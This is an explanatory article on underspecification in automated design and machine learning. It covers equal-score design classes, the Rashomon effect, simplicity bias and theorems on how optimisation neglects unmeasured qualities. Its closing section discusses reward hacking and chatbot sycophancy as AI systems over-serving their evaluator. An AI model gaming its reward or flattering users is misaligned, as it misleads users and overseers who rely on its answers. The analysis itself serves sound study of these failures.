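# Underspecification in automated design: designs an evaluator cannot tell apart but that differ in reality

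## What an evaluator can and cannot tell apart

In automated design, a computer searches through candidates for a machine part, a circuit, a drug molecule or a piece of software, and keeps the ones that score best. People decide which candidates the program may try and how to score them, and the program often tries many thousands. Training a machine-learning model works the same way. The candidates are different settings of the model's internal numbers, and the score measures how well the model predicts some set of data.

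Underspecification occurs when many candidates get the same or nearly the same score but behave differently in use. The name comes from a paper on trained models, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020), but the condition can arise wherever a score leaves something out.

For example, an engineer designing a bracket to hold a pipe to a wall might give a program the available space, the bolt positions and the load, and ask for the stiffest shape below a certain weight. This is topology optimisation, which usually minimises compliance, roughly how far a structure gives under its load. The shape with the lowest compliance can still be a poor choice in practice. *Optimal Design of Responsive Structures* (2021) notes that it generally needs detail at several length scales, which makes it hard to manufacture. It may also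 buckle easily, according to *Revisiting topology optimization with buckling constraints* (2018). There are also many shapes to choose from. *SimJEB* (2021) is a public collection of 381 brackets from a single contest, the GE Jet Engine Bracket Challenge.

Suppose the program returns a bracket with one diagonal strut leaning left. If the block, the bolts and the load are symmetrical, the bracket's mirror image has the same stiffness and weight. But the fitter can reach the bolts only from the left, and the left-leaning strut is in the way.

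A *design* is anything a search can return, such as the shape of the bracket, a circuit, a molecule, a program or a trained model. The *evaluator* is the procedure that turns a design into the score the search uses. For the bracket, this is a simulation of it under load and a calculation of its weight. The *true value* of a design is how good it is in its intended use, including for the fitter. An *unrewarded degree of freedom* is a feature of the design that can change without directly changing the score, such as the direction in which the strut leans.

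### Classes of equal score

E(d) is the score the evaluator gives a design d, and V(d) is the design's true value. Two designs d and d′ belong to the same *equivalence class* when E(d) = E(d′). Every design belongs to exactly one class, so the classes form a partition of the design space. A search that uses only E can move towards classes with better scores, but within a class the score gives no reason to return one design over another.

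The possible harm in a class is its spread, the highest true value V among its designs minus the lowest. Brackets that differ only in their serial numbers have no spread, so it doesn't matter which one is chosen, but the mirror-image brackets have a large spread. The number of designs in a class is a poor guide to the possible harm, because two designs can differ more in true value than a million interchangeable ones.

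In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) tried to build that difference into a measure of size. Their "degree of underspecification" is the share of a model family taken up by the largest group of models that all have low error on the training and validation data but make distinct predictions on almost all inputs from elsewhere. The requirement for distinct predictions keeps duplicates out of the count. Taken literally, it is too strict for the yes/no predictions they consider, because among any three such models, some pair must agree on at least a third of the inputs. In practice, they use a more workable indicator, the number of differing models they can train.

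*Resolution* is how finely an evaluator divides designs into classes. A *refinement* splits existing classes and merges none, so designs with equal new scores also had equal old scores. Each new class sits inside an old one, so its spread cannot be larger than the old one's, though it may be just as large. Adding paint colour to the bracket's score refines the evaluator without reducing the harmful differences within a class. Adding a term for buckling may not be a refinement at all. If the new score is a weighted sum, a stiff bracket that buckles easily can get the same total as a softer one that does not, even though the old score separated them.

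Scores can also differ by amounts too small to matter, such as a change in the sixth decimal place. Treating scores as equal when they differ by less than some tolerance doesn't partition the designs, because this kind of equality isn't transitive. With a tolerance of 1, a bracket scoring 100.0 ties with one scoring 100.8, which ties with a third scoring 101.6, but the first and third don't tie. *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (Luce, 1956) works out the mathematics of this for human preferences, where indifference isn't transitive because people can't perceive very small differences in utility.

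In practice, there are two ways to deal with this intransitivity. One is to sort scores into bins, for instance by rounding to whole numbers. This gives separate classes, with each design in exactly one, but the edges are arbitrary. Rounding puts 99.6 and 100.4 in the same bin but separates 100.4 from 100.6. The other is to use the *near-optimal set*, which contains all designs whose score lies within a stated tolerance of the best. Each design is compared only with the best score, so intransitivity does not cause a problem.

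In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) take a near-optimal set, all predictors with an error of at most some small ε, and divide it into equivalence classes. Two predictors are in the same class if they give identical answers on every item of a finite dataset. In their example, photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand. One model classifies by the animal and another by the background. Both classify all the photographs correctly, but they are in different classes if the dataset includes even one picture of a cow in the desert.

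### Pass/fail tests, and a design with ten features

Many evaluators are lists of tests that a design either passes or fails. With n tests, there are at most 2ⁿ patterns of results, each defining a class of designs the evaluator cannot tell apart (fewer if passing one test implies passing another). Twenty tests can give 1,048,576 classes, but a successful search ends in the one class that passes every test, and the others matter only as stages on the way. If the score is just the number of passes, there are only 21 classes, and the top one has the same members as before. Adding a test reduces the possible harm within the top class only if some design that passes all the old tests would fail the new one.

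Suppose a design has ten yes/no features, so there are 1,024 possible designs, and the evaluator reads six of the features and returns their pattern. This gives 2⁶ = 64 classes, each with 2⁴ = 16 designs that differ only in the four unread features. Suppose also that each feature has a right setting, and that a design's true value is the number of features set right. If the search reaches the class with all six read features right, true value within that class still ranges from 6 to 10. A design chosen at random from the class has two of the four unread features right on average, and has a 1 in 16 chance of having all four right.

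Reading a seventh feature would double the number of classes to 128, halve their size to 8 and improve the odds to 1 in 8. An engineer can also examine an unread feature without adding it to the score. A *stress test* does this by checking a specific required behaviour that the ordinary score does not measure. A test is *held-out* if the search has no access to its content or results, whether or not it measures a feature the score leaves out. A held-out test that depends on the same six features as the score will give all 16 designs the same mark.

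The figure of 1 in 16 assumes that the choice within the class is uniformly random. Few real searches choose that way.

### Ties, wrong rankings and noise

The mirror-image brackets are a tie, with E(d) = E(d′) although V(d) and V(d′) differ. In a wrong ranking, the worse design scores higher, so E(d) > E(d′) although V(d) < V(d′). For example, a bracket with very slender struts may beat a sturdier one on stiffness for its weight and then buckle in service, and a better search is more likely to return the slender one. This can happen even when the simulated stiffness is correct, because stiffness is only part of what the buyer wants. If the simulator does make a mistake, such as overrating the stiffness of very thin walls, a design that scores well because of that mistake is an *exploit*.

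Noise is variation in the score when the evaluator tests the same design more than once. A rig that bends real brackets has noise, but a deterministic simulator has none, even if its scores are wrong. Averaging over 100 bending tests cuts the random error to a tenth, and may show that two brackets that seemed tied are not. Averaging cannot separate the mirror images, because their expected scores are identical, and it only makes a wrong ranking more certain. The evaluator has to depend on something new to break a tie, whereas somebody has to correct the evaluator or change what it rewards to fix a wrong ranking. Noise can also hide a tie, because two designs with identical expected scores will nearly always get different readings, and the higher reading looks like a reason to choose that design.

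Unrewarded features can change in two ways over repeated runs of a search. *Free drift* does not affect the score, so it can differ from run to run, as the lean of the strut can. *Directional distortion* goes the same way in every run because it helps the score indirectly. For example, the bracket's score has no term for buckling, but removing material that adds little stiffness saves weight and leaves thin struts.

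The ten-feature example produces a distortion if feature 1, which the evaluator reads, and feature 7, which it does not, cannot both be right. The top class then has 8 members instead of 16, and feature 7 is wrong in all of them. Features 8, 9 and 10 still drift. The chance of getting all four unread features right falls from 1 in 16 to zero, so running the search again does not help. The computer scientists Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell have proved a theorem about unrewarded qualities that compete in this way with rewarded ones.

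A defect that appears in every run is evidence of distortion, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because a program that begins each search from the same starting shape may always leave a feature that doesn't affect the score at its starting value. A better check is to force the feature to its correct setting, let the search readjust everything else, and see whether the best attainable score drops. Forcing feature 7 to its correct setting lowers that score from six to five, while forcing the strut to lean right does not lower it.

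Engineers run searches of this form for practical reasons. *Topology optimization with a closed cavity exclusion constraint for additive manufacturing* (2021) solves one stiffness problem with and without a ban on sealed hollows, which can trap loose powder inside a printed part. If the best achievable stiffness is lower with the ban, the hollow was making the part stiffer. According to the paper, it is difficult to reach the best permitted shape by starting from the unrestricted one, so planning to fix the hollow later is risky.

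### Equations, markets and Rashomon

The simplest analogue is a system of equations with more unknowns than independent equations. Infinitely many pairs of numbers satisfy x + y = 10, and a better solving method cannot narrow them down to one. Such a system can still determine some of its unknowns. If x + y = 4 and x + y + z = 10, then z must be 6, although x and y remain undetermined.

Economists met this problem in market data. According to Dufour and Hsiao (2006), Working and Wright were the first to raise it, in papers from 1915 to 1928. Each observation is a price and a quantity, at the point where that period's demand and supply curves crossed. In *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, Koopmans (1949) imagined a prankster who knows both true equations. He adds two thirds of the demand equation to one third of the supply equation and presents the result as the demand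 equation, then makes a false supply equation the same way with different weights. The false pair has the form and signs that the theory requires, and it fits all data that the true pair fits. Unless the theory specifies more about the random shifts in the two curves, no number of observations will expose him. Koopmans assumed unlimited data to separate this problem from sampling error. A tie between designs differs from noise in the same way, because more data would not break it.

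A variable that belongs in only one equation can reveal a false equation made by mixing supply and demand. Suppose rainfall affects the supply of a crop but has no place in the demand equation. A false demand equation with some supply mixed into it will contain rainfall, which shows that it is false. We can then recover the demand equation, but still not the supply equation.

Koopmans and Reiersol (1950), in *The Identification of Structural Characteristics*, generalized this. They call two structures observationally equivalent if both generate the same distribution of observed data, and they count a characteristic as identified if it has the same value in every structure equivalent to the true one. Likewise, a score identifies a feature of a design if that feature is the same throughout the winning class. They also insisted that a model's assumptions rest on prior knowledge of the subject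 rather than being chosen because they yield an answer. The vocabulary has since grown, and Lewbel (2019), in *The Identification Zoo*, found over two dozen terms for identification in use.

Leo Breiman (2001) gave the idea its popular name in statistics, the "Rashomon Effect", after the Japanese film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses agree on the facts of a crime but tell very different stories about it. The term refers to the existence of many different models with about the same minimum error. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five of 30 variables for a linear regression, and in general many of them come within 1 per cent of the lowest error. Breiman printed three possible equations of this kind, and their only overlap is one variable that appears in two of them. He also reported training a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, with new random starting weights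 each time, and finding 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

Those 32 networks are nearly interchangeable for predicting more data of the same sort. Their differences appear in other uses, such as when a scientist wants to know which variables matter. D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, compares the effect to a lack of identification. He says he noticed only after his own team's much larger study that Breiman had already run a small version of it.

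How far the effect extends is not quite settled. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, attributes it to noise. When outcomes are noisy, complex models generalise badly, so analysts turn to simpler model families, in which a larger fraction of models score about equally well. She expects less of the effect where the input fixes the answer, such as whether a photograph shows a chair. D'Amour says the effect becomes more pronounced as model families grow, and his examples include image classifiers. Rudin's argument is about the share of a family that scores alike, while D'Amour's is about how differently the high scorers behave on inputs outside the test data, which is what matters for the harm a tie can do. Both can be right, because even a tiny share of an enormous family can contain models that behave very differently.

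Rudin treats the near-optimal set as an opportunity. If many models score alike, some of them are probably simple enough to fit on an index card. Software can now list every accurate, sparse decision tree for a given dataset, so an analyst can choose a readable one with little or no loss of accuracy.

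## Theory: what decides between designs with the same score

When several designs have the same score, the search procedure determines which one is returned, and it rarely gives each an equal chance. The result can depend on where the search starts, on biases built into the search method, and on how many ways the program can represent each design. The first two matter even in a problem with only two variables.

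### Two pumps

Suppose two pumps, with flows x1 and x2, must together deliver one litre per second. A negative flow means that a pump runs backwards. The evaluator measures the error as (x1 + x2 − 1)², which is zero for infinitely many pairs of flows.

Gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, starts from some values and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that reduces the error fastest. In this problem, every step changes x1 and x2 by the same amount. The total is 1 too low at both (0, 0) and (1, −1), so from either starting point the search adds 0.5 to each flow. It returns (0.5, 0.5) from the first and (1.5, −0.5) from the second. Both answers have zero error, but in the second, one pump works against the other.

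The unrewarded degree of freedom is the difference x1 − x2. No step changes it, so the search returns whatever difference it started with, however long it runs. The difference varies from run to run if each run starts from random values, but it is always zero if every run starts from (0, 0), even though other differences would score equally well. In larger models, other settings of the search can matter too. D'Amour and colleagues warn that engineers choose starting values and step sizes for convenience, and that these choices can determine how a trained model behaves in use.

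### Regularisers, encodings and mutations

Many searches add a small penalty to the score, called a regulariser, to keep the numbers from growing large. With a penalty of 0.01(x1² + x2²), the best answer is about (0.4975, 0.4975) from either starting point. The penalty creates a new evaluator that has no tie, but it leads to equal flows whether or not they are good for the pumps. Its effect is also weak, so a search that stops early keeps most of the difference it started with. With a step size of 0.1, a search from (1, −1) gets the total flow right to within 1 per cent after 20 steps, while the difference between the pumps has only fallen from 2 to 1.92.

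The encoding is the way the program represents a design as numbers. Suppose the program stores the second flow as v, in units of two litres per second, so x2 = 2v. The pumps and the evaluator are the same as before, and there is no penalty. A change in v has twice the effect on the total as an equal change in x1, so gradient descent changes v twice as fast as x1, and the second flow grows four times as fast as the first. Starting from zero, the search returns (0.2, 0.8).

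An evolutionary search makes random changes to designs, following a rule called the mutation operator, and keeps the better designs. Suppose it is run on the design with ten yes/no features, four of which the evaluator does not read, and its operator is nine times as likely to switch a feature from yes to no as from no to yes. In the long run, each unread feature is "no" 90 per cent of the time. If "no" is right for all four, the chance of getting them all right is about 66 per cent, compared with 1 in 16 if both settings were equally likely. If "yes" is right for all four, the chance is 1 in 10,000.

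### Neutral networks

Many mutations are neutral, meaning they neither help nor harm the organism, so biologists have studied ties for decades. In *Evolutionary Rate at the Molecular Level* (1968), the geneticist Motoo Kimura estimated that mammals replace the letters of their DNA so fast that many of the mutations had to be neutral. His 1991 review, *The neutral theory of molecular evolution*, attributes the overwhelming majority of evolutionary changes at the molecular level to the random spread of neutral mutations. Biologists still argue about how large that share is, according to *Half a Century of Controversy*.

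A large population does not stop this drift. In a population of N individuals with one copy of each gene, a new neutral mutation has a 1 in N chance of eventually spreading to everyone. But N individuals produce N times as many mutations as one does, so the average rate at which neutral mutations spread to everyone does not depend on population size.

RNA folding shows how the number of encodings matters. An RNA molecule is a chain of four kinds of chemical letter, and it folds as some letters pair with each other. If only the folded structure affects fitness, all sequences that fold the same way have the same fitness. In *From Sequences to Shapes and Back* (1994), Schuster, Fontana and colleagues found far more sequences than structures, with a few common structures and many rare ones. Sequences with the same structure form neutral networks, which a population can move through by small mutations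 without changing the structure.

These networks can consist of separate pieces. Aguirre, Buldú and colleagues (2011), in *Topological Structure of the Space of Phenotypes*, folded all 4¹² (about 17 million) sequences of 12 letters. They found 57 structures, whose networks formed 645 separate pieces, about 11 per structure. A population that changes one letter at a time and keeps its structure can't cross from one piece to another, so its starting point still limits which sequences it can reach.

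The differences in frequency are enormous. For sequences of 20 letters, the commonest structure has about ten orders of magnitude more sequences than the rarest, according to *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace*. Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The arrival of the frequent*, worked out what this does to an evolving population. Let N be the population size, L the length of the sequence and μ the chance that a given letter mutates in one generation. Let φ be the fraction of mutations from the current structure that produce some new structure. The population then produces the new structure about NLμφ times per generation. The chance that it has not appeared after T generations is exp(−NLμφT), which falls to one half when

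T = ln 2 / (NLμφ).

A structure that mutations produce a thousand times less often takes about a thousand times longer to appear. This prediction assumes a diverse population. In simulations of 100 molecules, each 20 letters long, structures took longer to appear than predicted because similar sequences have similar neighbours, but the waiting time was still inversely proportional to how often mutations produce the structure. The most frequent structures appeared after about 1,000 generations. After two billion generations, more than 42 per cent of the structures within one mutation of the starting network had still not appeared.

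Schaper and Louis also simulated 1,000 molecules that could evolve towards either of two fitter structures. Mutations produced one about 45 times as often as the other. The frequent structure was much more likely to take over the population, even when the rare one was much fitter. No single mutation led from one to the other, so a population that had settled on the frequent structure was stuck there. The number of encodings can therefore decide between designs even when their scores differ.

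Counting sequences gives only a rough prediction, because a population does not spread evenly over a network. *Neutral quasispecies evolution and the maximal entropy random walk* finds that in a network of 17,557 sequences, the expected share of the population on each sequence varies over seven orders of magnitude. Narrow ridges connect parts of the network, and few members of the population reach the outer parts.

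Similar biases appear outside RNA. *A simple model captures key characteristics of biological non-deterministic genotype-phenotype maps* finds that some forms are more frequent than others in models of protein folding and of self-assembling tiles. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* reports this bias in Richard Dawkins's biomorphs, branching figures that a computer program draws from a short list of numbers. Biomorphs are closer to engineering because a person designed their encoding.

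### Simplicity bias

Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, proposed a general rule for which outputs are common. They measure how complex an output x is by the length of the shortest program that prints it. A thousand 1s in a row are simple, and a thousand coin tosses are almost certainly complex. No method can compute this length in general, so they approximate it with a measure K̃(x) based on data compression. If P(x) is the chance that a randomly chosen input produces x, their bound is

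P(x) ≲ 2^(−aK̃(x) − b),

where a and b are constants that depend on the map from inputs to outputs. For RNA sequences of 55 letters, a is 0.32, so raising the complexity by 31 lowers the maximum probability about a thousandfold.

The argument for the bound uses a code that, like Morse code, gives common items short code words. Anyone who has the map can build this code by listing the map's outputs with their probabilities. An output with probability P then needs a code word of about log₂(1/P) bits, so a probable output has a short description. A complex output cannot be probable because it has no short description.

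The argument works only if the map is easy to describe, since otherwise the description of an output would have to include a long description of the map. Dingle and colleagues also require many more inputs than outputs, a large number of outputs, and a nonlinear map. The map also must not produce many outputs like the digits of π, which a short program can print but compression software cannot shorten.

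The bound is only an upper limit on an output's probability, so simple outputs can be rare too. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* shows that outputs far below the limit come from unusually simple inputs. There are few simple inputs, so a random draw seldom produces these outputs. The bound also applies to individual outputs, so complex outputs as a group can still be more likely than simple ones if there are enough of them.

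Some maps have strong biases unrelated to simplicity. Dingle and colleagues tested a map that multiplies its input by a 32 × 32 table of random plus and minus ones, then turns the results into zeros and ones. More than half of the inputs led to fewer than 0.1 per cent of the outputs, but these common outputs were no simpler than the others. Which outputs were common depended on the particular numbers in the table. An engineering encoding with many arbitrary constants might behave the same way. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* notes that nobody has yet determined which systems show simplicity bias.

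### Does training choose by volume?

A neural network's design is the function it computes, and its encoding is the setting of its parameters. A function's volume is the share of all parameter settings that produce it. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) argued that simple functions have much larger volumes than complex ones. This difference would affect training only if training tends to find functions with large volumes.

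In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested this for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each step from a small random batch of data. In their main experiment, they trained a network a million times on the same 10,000 handwritten digits to tell even digits from odd ones. They stopped each run once the network made no mistakes on those digits, then recorded how it labelled 100 others. A network of this size could fit the training data and still label the other 100 in any of about 10³⁰ possible ways. They also estimated how often each labelling would come up if they drew the network's internal numbers at random and kept only the networks that fitted the training data.

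The two methods agreed closely. The same few tens of labellings made up 90 per cent of the results from training and 90 per cent of those from random draws. For these labellings, the probability under training was usually within a factor of ten of the probability under random draws. Changing the training method or the batch size had a small but measurable effect.

This is good evidence that volume matters, but the tasks were small and had only two possible answers, and the random-draw probabilities came from an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks. Mingard and colleagues also treated two networks as the same function if they agreed on 100 ordinary test items, although such networks could still behave differently on other kinds of input.

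Theoretical work gives reasons to doubt that SGD matches random sampling exactly. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) solves a simplified model in which SGD eventually settles on a line in the space of settings. A line has zero volume in a space of many dimensions, whereas random sampling would spread over the whole space. This doesn't directly contradict Mingard and colleagues, because many settings can produce the same function.

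*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) says that training real networks probably does not sample settings exactly as random draws would. It proposes the weaker claim that the network's structure makes simple functions abundant and that training picks among the low-error settings without much bias. On that view, volume is a good guide to which function training will return when the volumes differ a millionfold, but not when they differ only twofold.

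### Where an unrewarded feature ends up

An unrewarded feature should therefore stay near its starting value or move towards values that many encodings produce, regardless of its effect on the design's true value. Suppose the strut leans left in 99 per cent of the encodings of the best-scoring brackets. A search that samples those encodings evenly will return a left-leaning strut 99 times in 100, even if the fitter needs it to lean right.

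This is still free drift, but there is about a 90 per cent chance that ten runs will all give a left-leaning strut, so a defect that recurs every time may come from the encoding. Forcing the strut to lean right can also mislead, because it leaves far fewer good encodings for the search to find. A short run may then return a worse bracket and make the defect look like a distortion.

Another useful check is to change the encoding and keep the evaluator. If the strut then leans right more often, the old encoding was at least part of the cause. A distortion in the evaluator's scores should persist as long as the search still finds the best-scoring designs, because those designs are the same under both encodings.

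### When the simple design is wrong

Simplicity bias might make ties harmless if simple designs are both common and likely to work well. The results on handwritten digits support this. Only about 1 in 10²⁵ of the possible labellings has three or fewer mistakes, yet the trained networks averaged about two. Simplicity bias helped because the correct labelling was simple for the network compared with the alternatives.

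In other tasks, a wrong rule is simpler than the right one. If the task is to tell cows on grass from camels on sand in photographs, a rule about the background colour is much shorter than a description of either animal. A general preference for shape over colour would not solve the problem, because colour can be the better guide for traffic signs, as Teney and colleagues point out. When they forced several models to rely on different features, the models found useful features that ordinary training had ignored.

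Simplicity bias also does not guarantee the same mistake each time. D'Amour and colleagues found that training runs that differed only in their random seed could produce models that relied on different shortcuts.

In mechanical design, a symmetrical bracket has a shorter description than an asymmetrical one because one half determines the other, but the person installing the bracket may need an asymmetrical one.

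For example, suppose a program must identify leap years, and the evaluator tests it on every year from 1901 to 2099. The rule "divisible by four" passes all 199 tests. The correct rule also passes, but it is longer because it requires century years to be divisible by 400. The two rules disagree about 1900 and 2100, which are just outside the tested range. A search biased towards short programs will usually return the wrong rule, but adding a test for 1900 would rule it out.

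## Theory: unrewarded qualities that cost something the score rewards

A feature can vary freely only if changing it leaves the best attainable score the same. The lean of a strut meets that condition, but many qualities people want in a design require material, time or effort.

Suppose the pipe bracket may weigh at most 500 grams, and 30 of those grams are a zinc coating that stops it from rusting. The simulation calculates stiffness but does not model rust. Removing the coating does not change the calculated stiffness, but it frees 30 grams that the search can use to thicken the struts. The best bare bracket is therefore stiffer than the best coated one. Any search that gets close enough to the best score will return bare steel, whatever its starting point, encoding or random seed.

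### Paying for one of two tasks

Economists know this problem from employment contracts. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) tries to explain, among other things, why so many employers pay fixed wages. In the standard theory, paying for output makes people work harder but also exposes them to risk, because output depends partly on luck. Holmstrom and Milgrom noted that this theory left it a puzzle why fixed wages are so common. Their model can explain them even where the employer has a good, objective measure of output and workers respond strongly to incentive pay.

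Most jobs involve more than one task. Suppose a machinist makes parts and also maintains the machine, and her employer can count the parts but can't observe the maintenance. On a fixed wage she gains nothing by neglecting either task, and may do a reasonable amount of both. If the employer pays her per part, every hour of maintenance costs her an hour of piece pay, so she does less of it. When the machine is valuable enough, the employer does better with a fixed wage. The count of parts is already accurate, so improving it would not help.

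The machinist may oil the machine out of habit or pride, but a design search has no such motives, so nothing stops it from removing the zinc coating once that weight is useful elsewhere. The nearest equivalent of weaker incentive pay is a weaker search, such as one that stops early.

### Russell's remark

The computer scientist Stuart Russell described the same problem for machines in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a comment on Jaron Lanier's essay *The Myth Of AI* (2014) on the website Edge. Russell wrote that if the objective depends on only some of the variables, optimisation "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable.

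*Edge instantiation*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, gives the example of a program that maximises the number of smiles. The solution with the most smiles also has the smallest ones. The article argues that the highest-scoring solutions systematically lie at an extreme edge of what is possible, so the program's solution is not a random pick from the many arrangements that count as smiles.

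The remark is too strong if it covers every variable that the objective leaves out. A left-out variable goes to an extreme when it competes with the rewarded ones for something limited. Smiles shrink because space is limited and smaller smiles leave room for more of them. With the two pumps, gradient descent never changes the difference between the flows, so it doesn't push that difference to an extreme.

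### A shared budget

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this competition. A design s has L attributes, and its true value to the user, U(s), is continuous and rises with each one. Resources are limited by a constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, where C is also continuous and rises with every attribute, so increasing any attribute uses up some of a shared budget. Each attribute has a lowest possible value, its floor. The score depends on only J of the L attributes, with J < L, and rises with each of those J. Their only assumption about the search method is that it eventually gets as close as possible to the best score.

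Their Theorem 1 states that if the search settles on one design, every attribute the score doesn't measure is at its floor. If one of these attributes were still above its floor, lowering it slightly would reduce C and free some of the budget. Because C is continuous, the search could use that budget to raise an attribute the score does measure. The new design would be feasible and have a higher score, so the search would not yet have reached the best design.

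Their example is a website that recommends content and has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The website's true value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers score only revenue and engagement quality.

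Suppose all four floors are zero. Without floors, the example would break the model's rule, because the square of a negative number grows as the number falls. The design with the highest score is (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0), which has a total of about 14.1. The best design for the user is (5, 5, 5, 5), which has a total of 20. Maximizing a score based on one attribute gives a total of 10, and maximizing one based on three gives 17.3.

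The search can improve the design a lot before making it worse. Suppose the website starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), where diversity and well-being are high and the total is 16. If the search raises the first two attributes together and lowers the other two together, the total rises to 20 at (5, 5, 5, 5). It then falls back to 16 at (7, 7, 1, 1) and ends at 14.1, below where it started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plot a similar rise and fall.

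Most of the loss in the unrewarded attributes comes with the last small gains in score. At (7, 7, 1, 1) the score is 14, only 1 per cent below its maximum. Accepting a score 10 per cent below the maximum leaves room for about 3.1 each of diversity and well-being, and a total of 18.9 across the four attributes. The near-optimal set can therefore contain much better designs than the highest-scoring one. How much better depends on the constraint. Under a limit on the sum of squares, the first units of a neglected attribute use very little of the budget, whereas under a limit on the plain sum each unit would lower the score by one.

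This example also shows how the first section's test, forcing a feature to its correct setting, works when a quality conflicts with something the score rewards. Holding well-being at 5 and letting the search adjust everything else lowers the best score from 14.1 to 12.2. This drop is the amount of score lost by requiring well-being, and it shows that a low value is a distortion.

### How much true value the search can destroy

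Under Theorem 1, a design with several attributes at their floors may still be acceptable if the floors are high enough. Theorem 2 gives the condition under which the loss has no limit. The condition concerns the set of feasible designs whose true value is at least u. If this set is compact (closed and bounded) for every u, then whichever attribute is left out, full optimisation ends at or below any chosen level of true value, provided the floor of an unread attribute is low enough. If the set is not compact for some u, this guarantee fails.

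Loosely, compactness means that going far enough in any direction leads to a design that is either impossible or bad. Suppose a design has two attributes, x and y, its true value is x + y, and the limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 16. The best total is 6, at (3, 3). Optimizing a score that measures only x pushes y to its floor, the lowest value allowed. With a floor of 0, x and the total are both about 3.9. With a floor of −100, x is almost exactly 4 and the total is about −96. Lowering the floor by 100 therefore adds less than 0.1 to the score but reduces the true value by almost 100.

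If the limit were x + y ≤ 6 instead, the search could push y down to −100 and x up to 106, and the total would still be 6. The designs with a total of at least 5 would form an unbounded strip. The user loses nothing because each unit of y given up allows one more unit of x, which is worth the same. If a unit of y were worth twice as much as a unit of x, the same search would end with a true value of −94, and letting y go lower would make it worse. A score that measured only y would not cause this harm. With diminishing returns, as in the first example, the trade eventually becomes harmful whichever attribute the score measures.

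Many physical qualities have a lower limit. A coating's thickness can't fall below zero, for example, so only Theorem 1 applies to it directly. Theorem 2 is more relevant to quantities that can keep getting worse, such as debt or pollution.

### Changing the score along the way

In practice, people watch the results and revise the score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell added this to the model by letting a person replace the score or switch off the search at regular intervals. This alone guarantees nothing, because before the first check the search could greatly lower an attribute the score omits for a tiny gain in one it includes. The safest choice in the worst case is therefore to switch the search off immediately.

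They therefore assume that the search is efficient, meaning that it lowers an attribute missing from the score only as far as the gain in score requires. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the rise in U per unit of the attribute divided by the rise in C, which is roughly the true value gained per unit of budget used on that attribute. Theorem 3 applies when the score includes the J most sensitive attributes and values them as the user does, while treating the others as fixed. In that case, every sufficiently small gain in score is also a gain in true value. Repeating this step keeps improving the design until the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive, as long as the search moves slowly compared with the interval between checks.

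On the website, an attribute with value s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). At (1, 1, 7, 7), this is 0.5 for revenue and engagement quality but only 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers' score is the right one to start with. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four sensitivities are 0.1, and the score should no longer guide the search, because the harm comes from using it beyond that point.

Another proposal is to hold constant every attribute the score leaves out. Optimizing a score that values the remaining attributes correctly can then only improve the design. If the score is also updated regularly, and each new score includes the most and the least sensitive attributes, the process eventually reaches the best design. From (1, 1, 7, 7), trading revenue against diversity gives (5, 1, 5, 7), and then trading engagement quality against well-being gives (5, 5, 5, 5).

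Both methods require knowledge about qualities that the designers left out because they were hard to measure. Holding well-being constant requires some way of telling whether it has changed. Updating the score requires only an occasional ranking of what matters most. A company might survey its users once a month even though it could not survey them about each of 10,000 candidate designs. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that keeping a large and partly unknown set of attributes constant is a hard problem.

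### The distortion index

Theorem 1 shows that attributes left out of the score suffer, but it does not rank them or cover attributes that are included in the score and valued wrongly. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, try to predict both the ranking and the effect of wrong values for AI systems. They adapt Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument, replacing the worker with an AI system. The system divides a limited amount of effort among N qualities, of which the evaluator measures K. More effort on a quality always improves it, but with diminishing returns.

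Their "distortion index" for quality i is

D_i = λ r_i/w_i + (1 − λ) if the evaluator measures it,

D_i = 1 − λ if the evaluator does not.

Here w_i is how much the designer values quality i, and r_i is the weight the evaluator gives it. The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the system's behaviour depends on the evaluator rather than on goals the system has taken over from its designer. Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing how the system behaves with and without evaluation. A bracket search optimises only its score, so λ = 1. Unmeasured qualities then have an index of zero and get no effort, as in Theorem 1.

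According to Wang and Huang, a measured quality gets too much effort if its index is above 1 and too little if below 1, while unmeasured qualities are neglected most. They use this to explain sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users. If the people who rate answers can't easily tell correct but uncomfortable answers from pleasing but wrong ones, the evaluator gives pleasing answers too much weight.

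A small example shows that part of this prediction is wrong. Suppose a chatbot's designer values three qualities equally, the evaluator measures two of them, λ is 0.5, and each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it.

| Quality | w | r | D | Ideal share of effort | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasing the user | 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 33% | 81% |
| Accuracy | 1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 33% | 16% |
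| Brevity | 1 | not measured | 0.5 | 33% | 3% |

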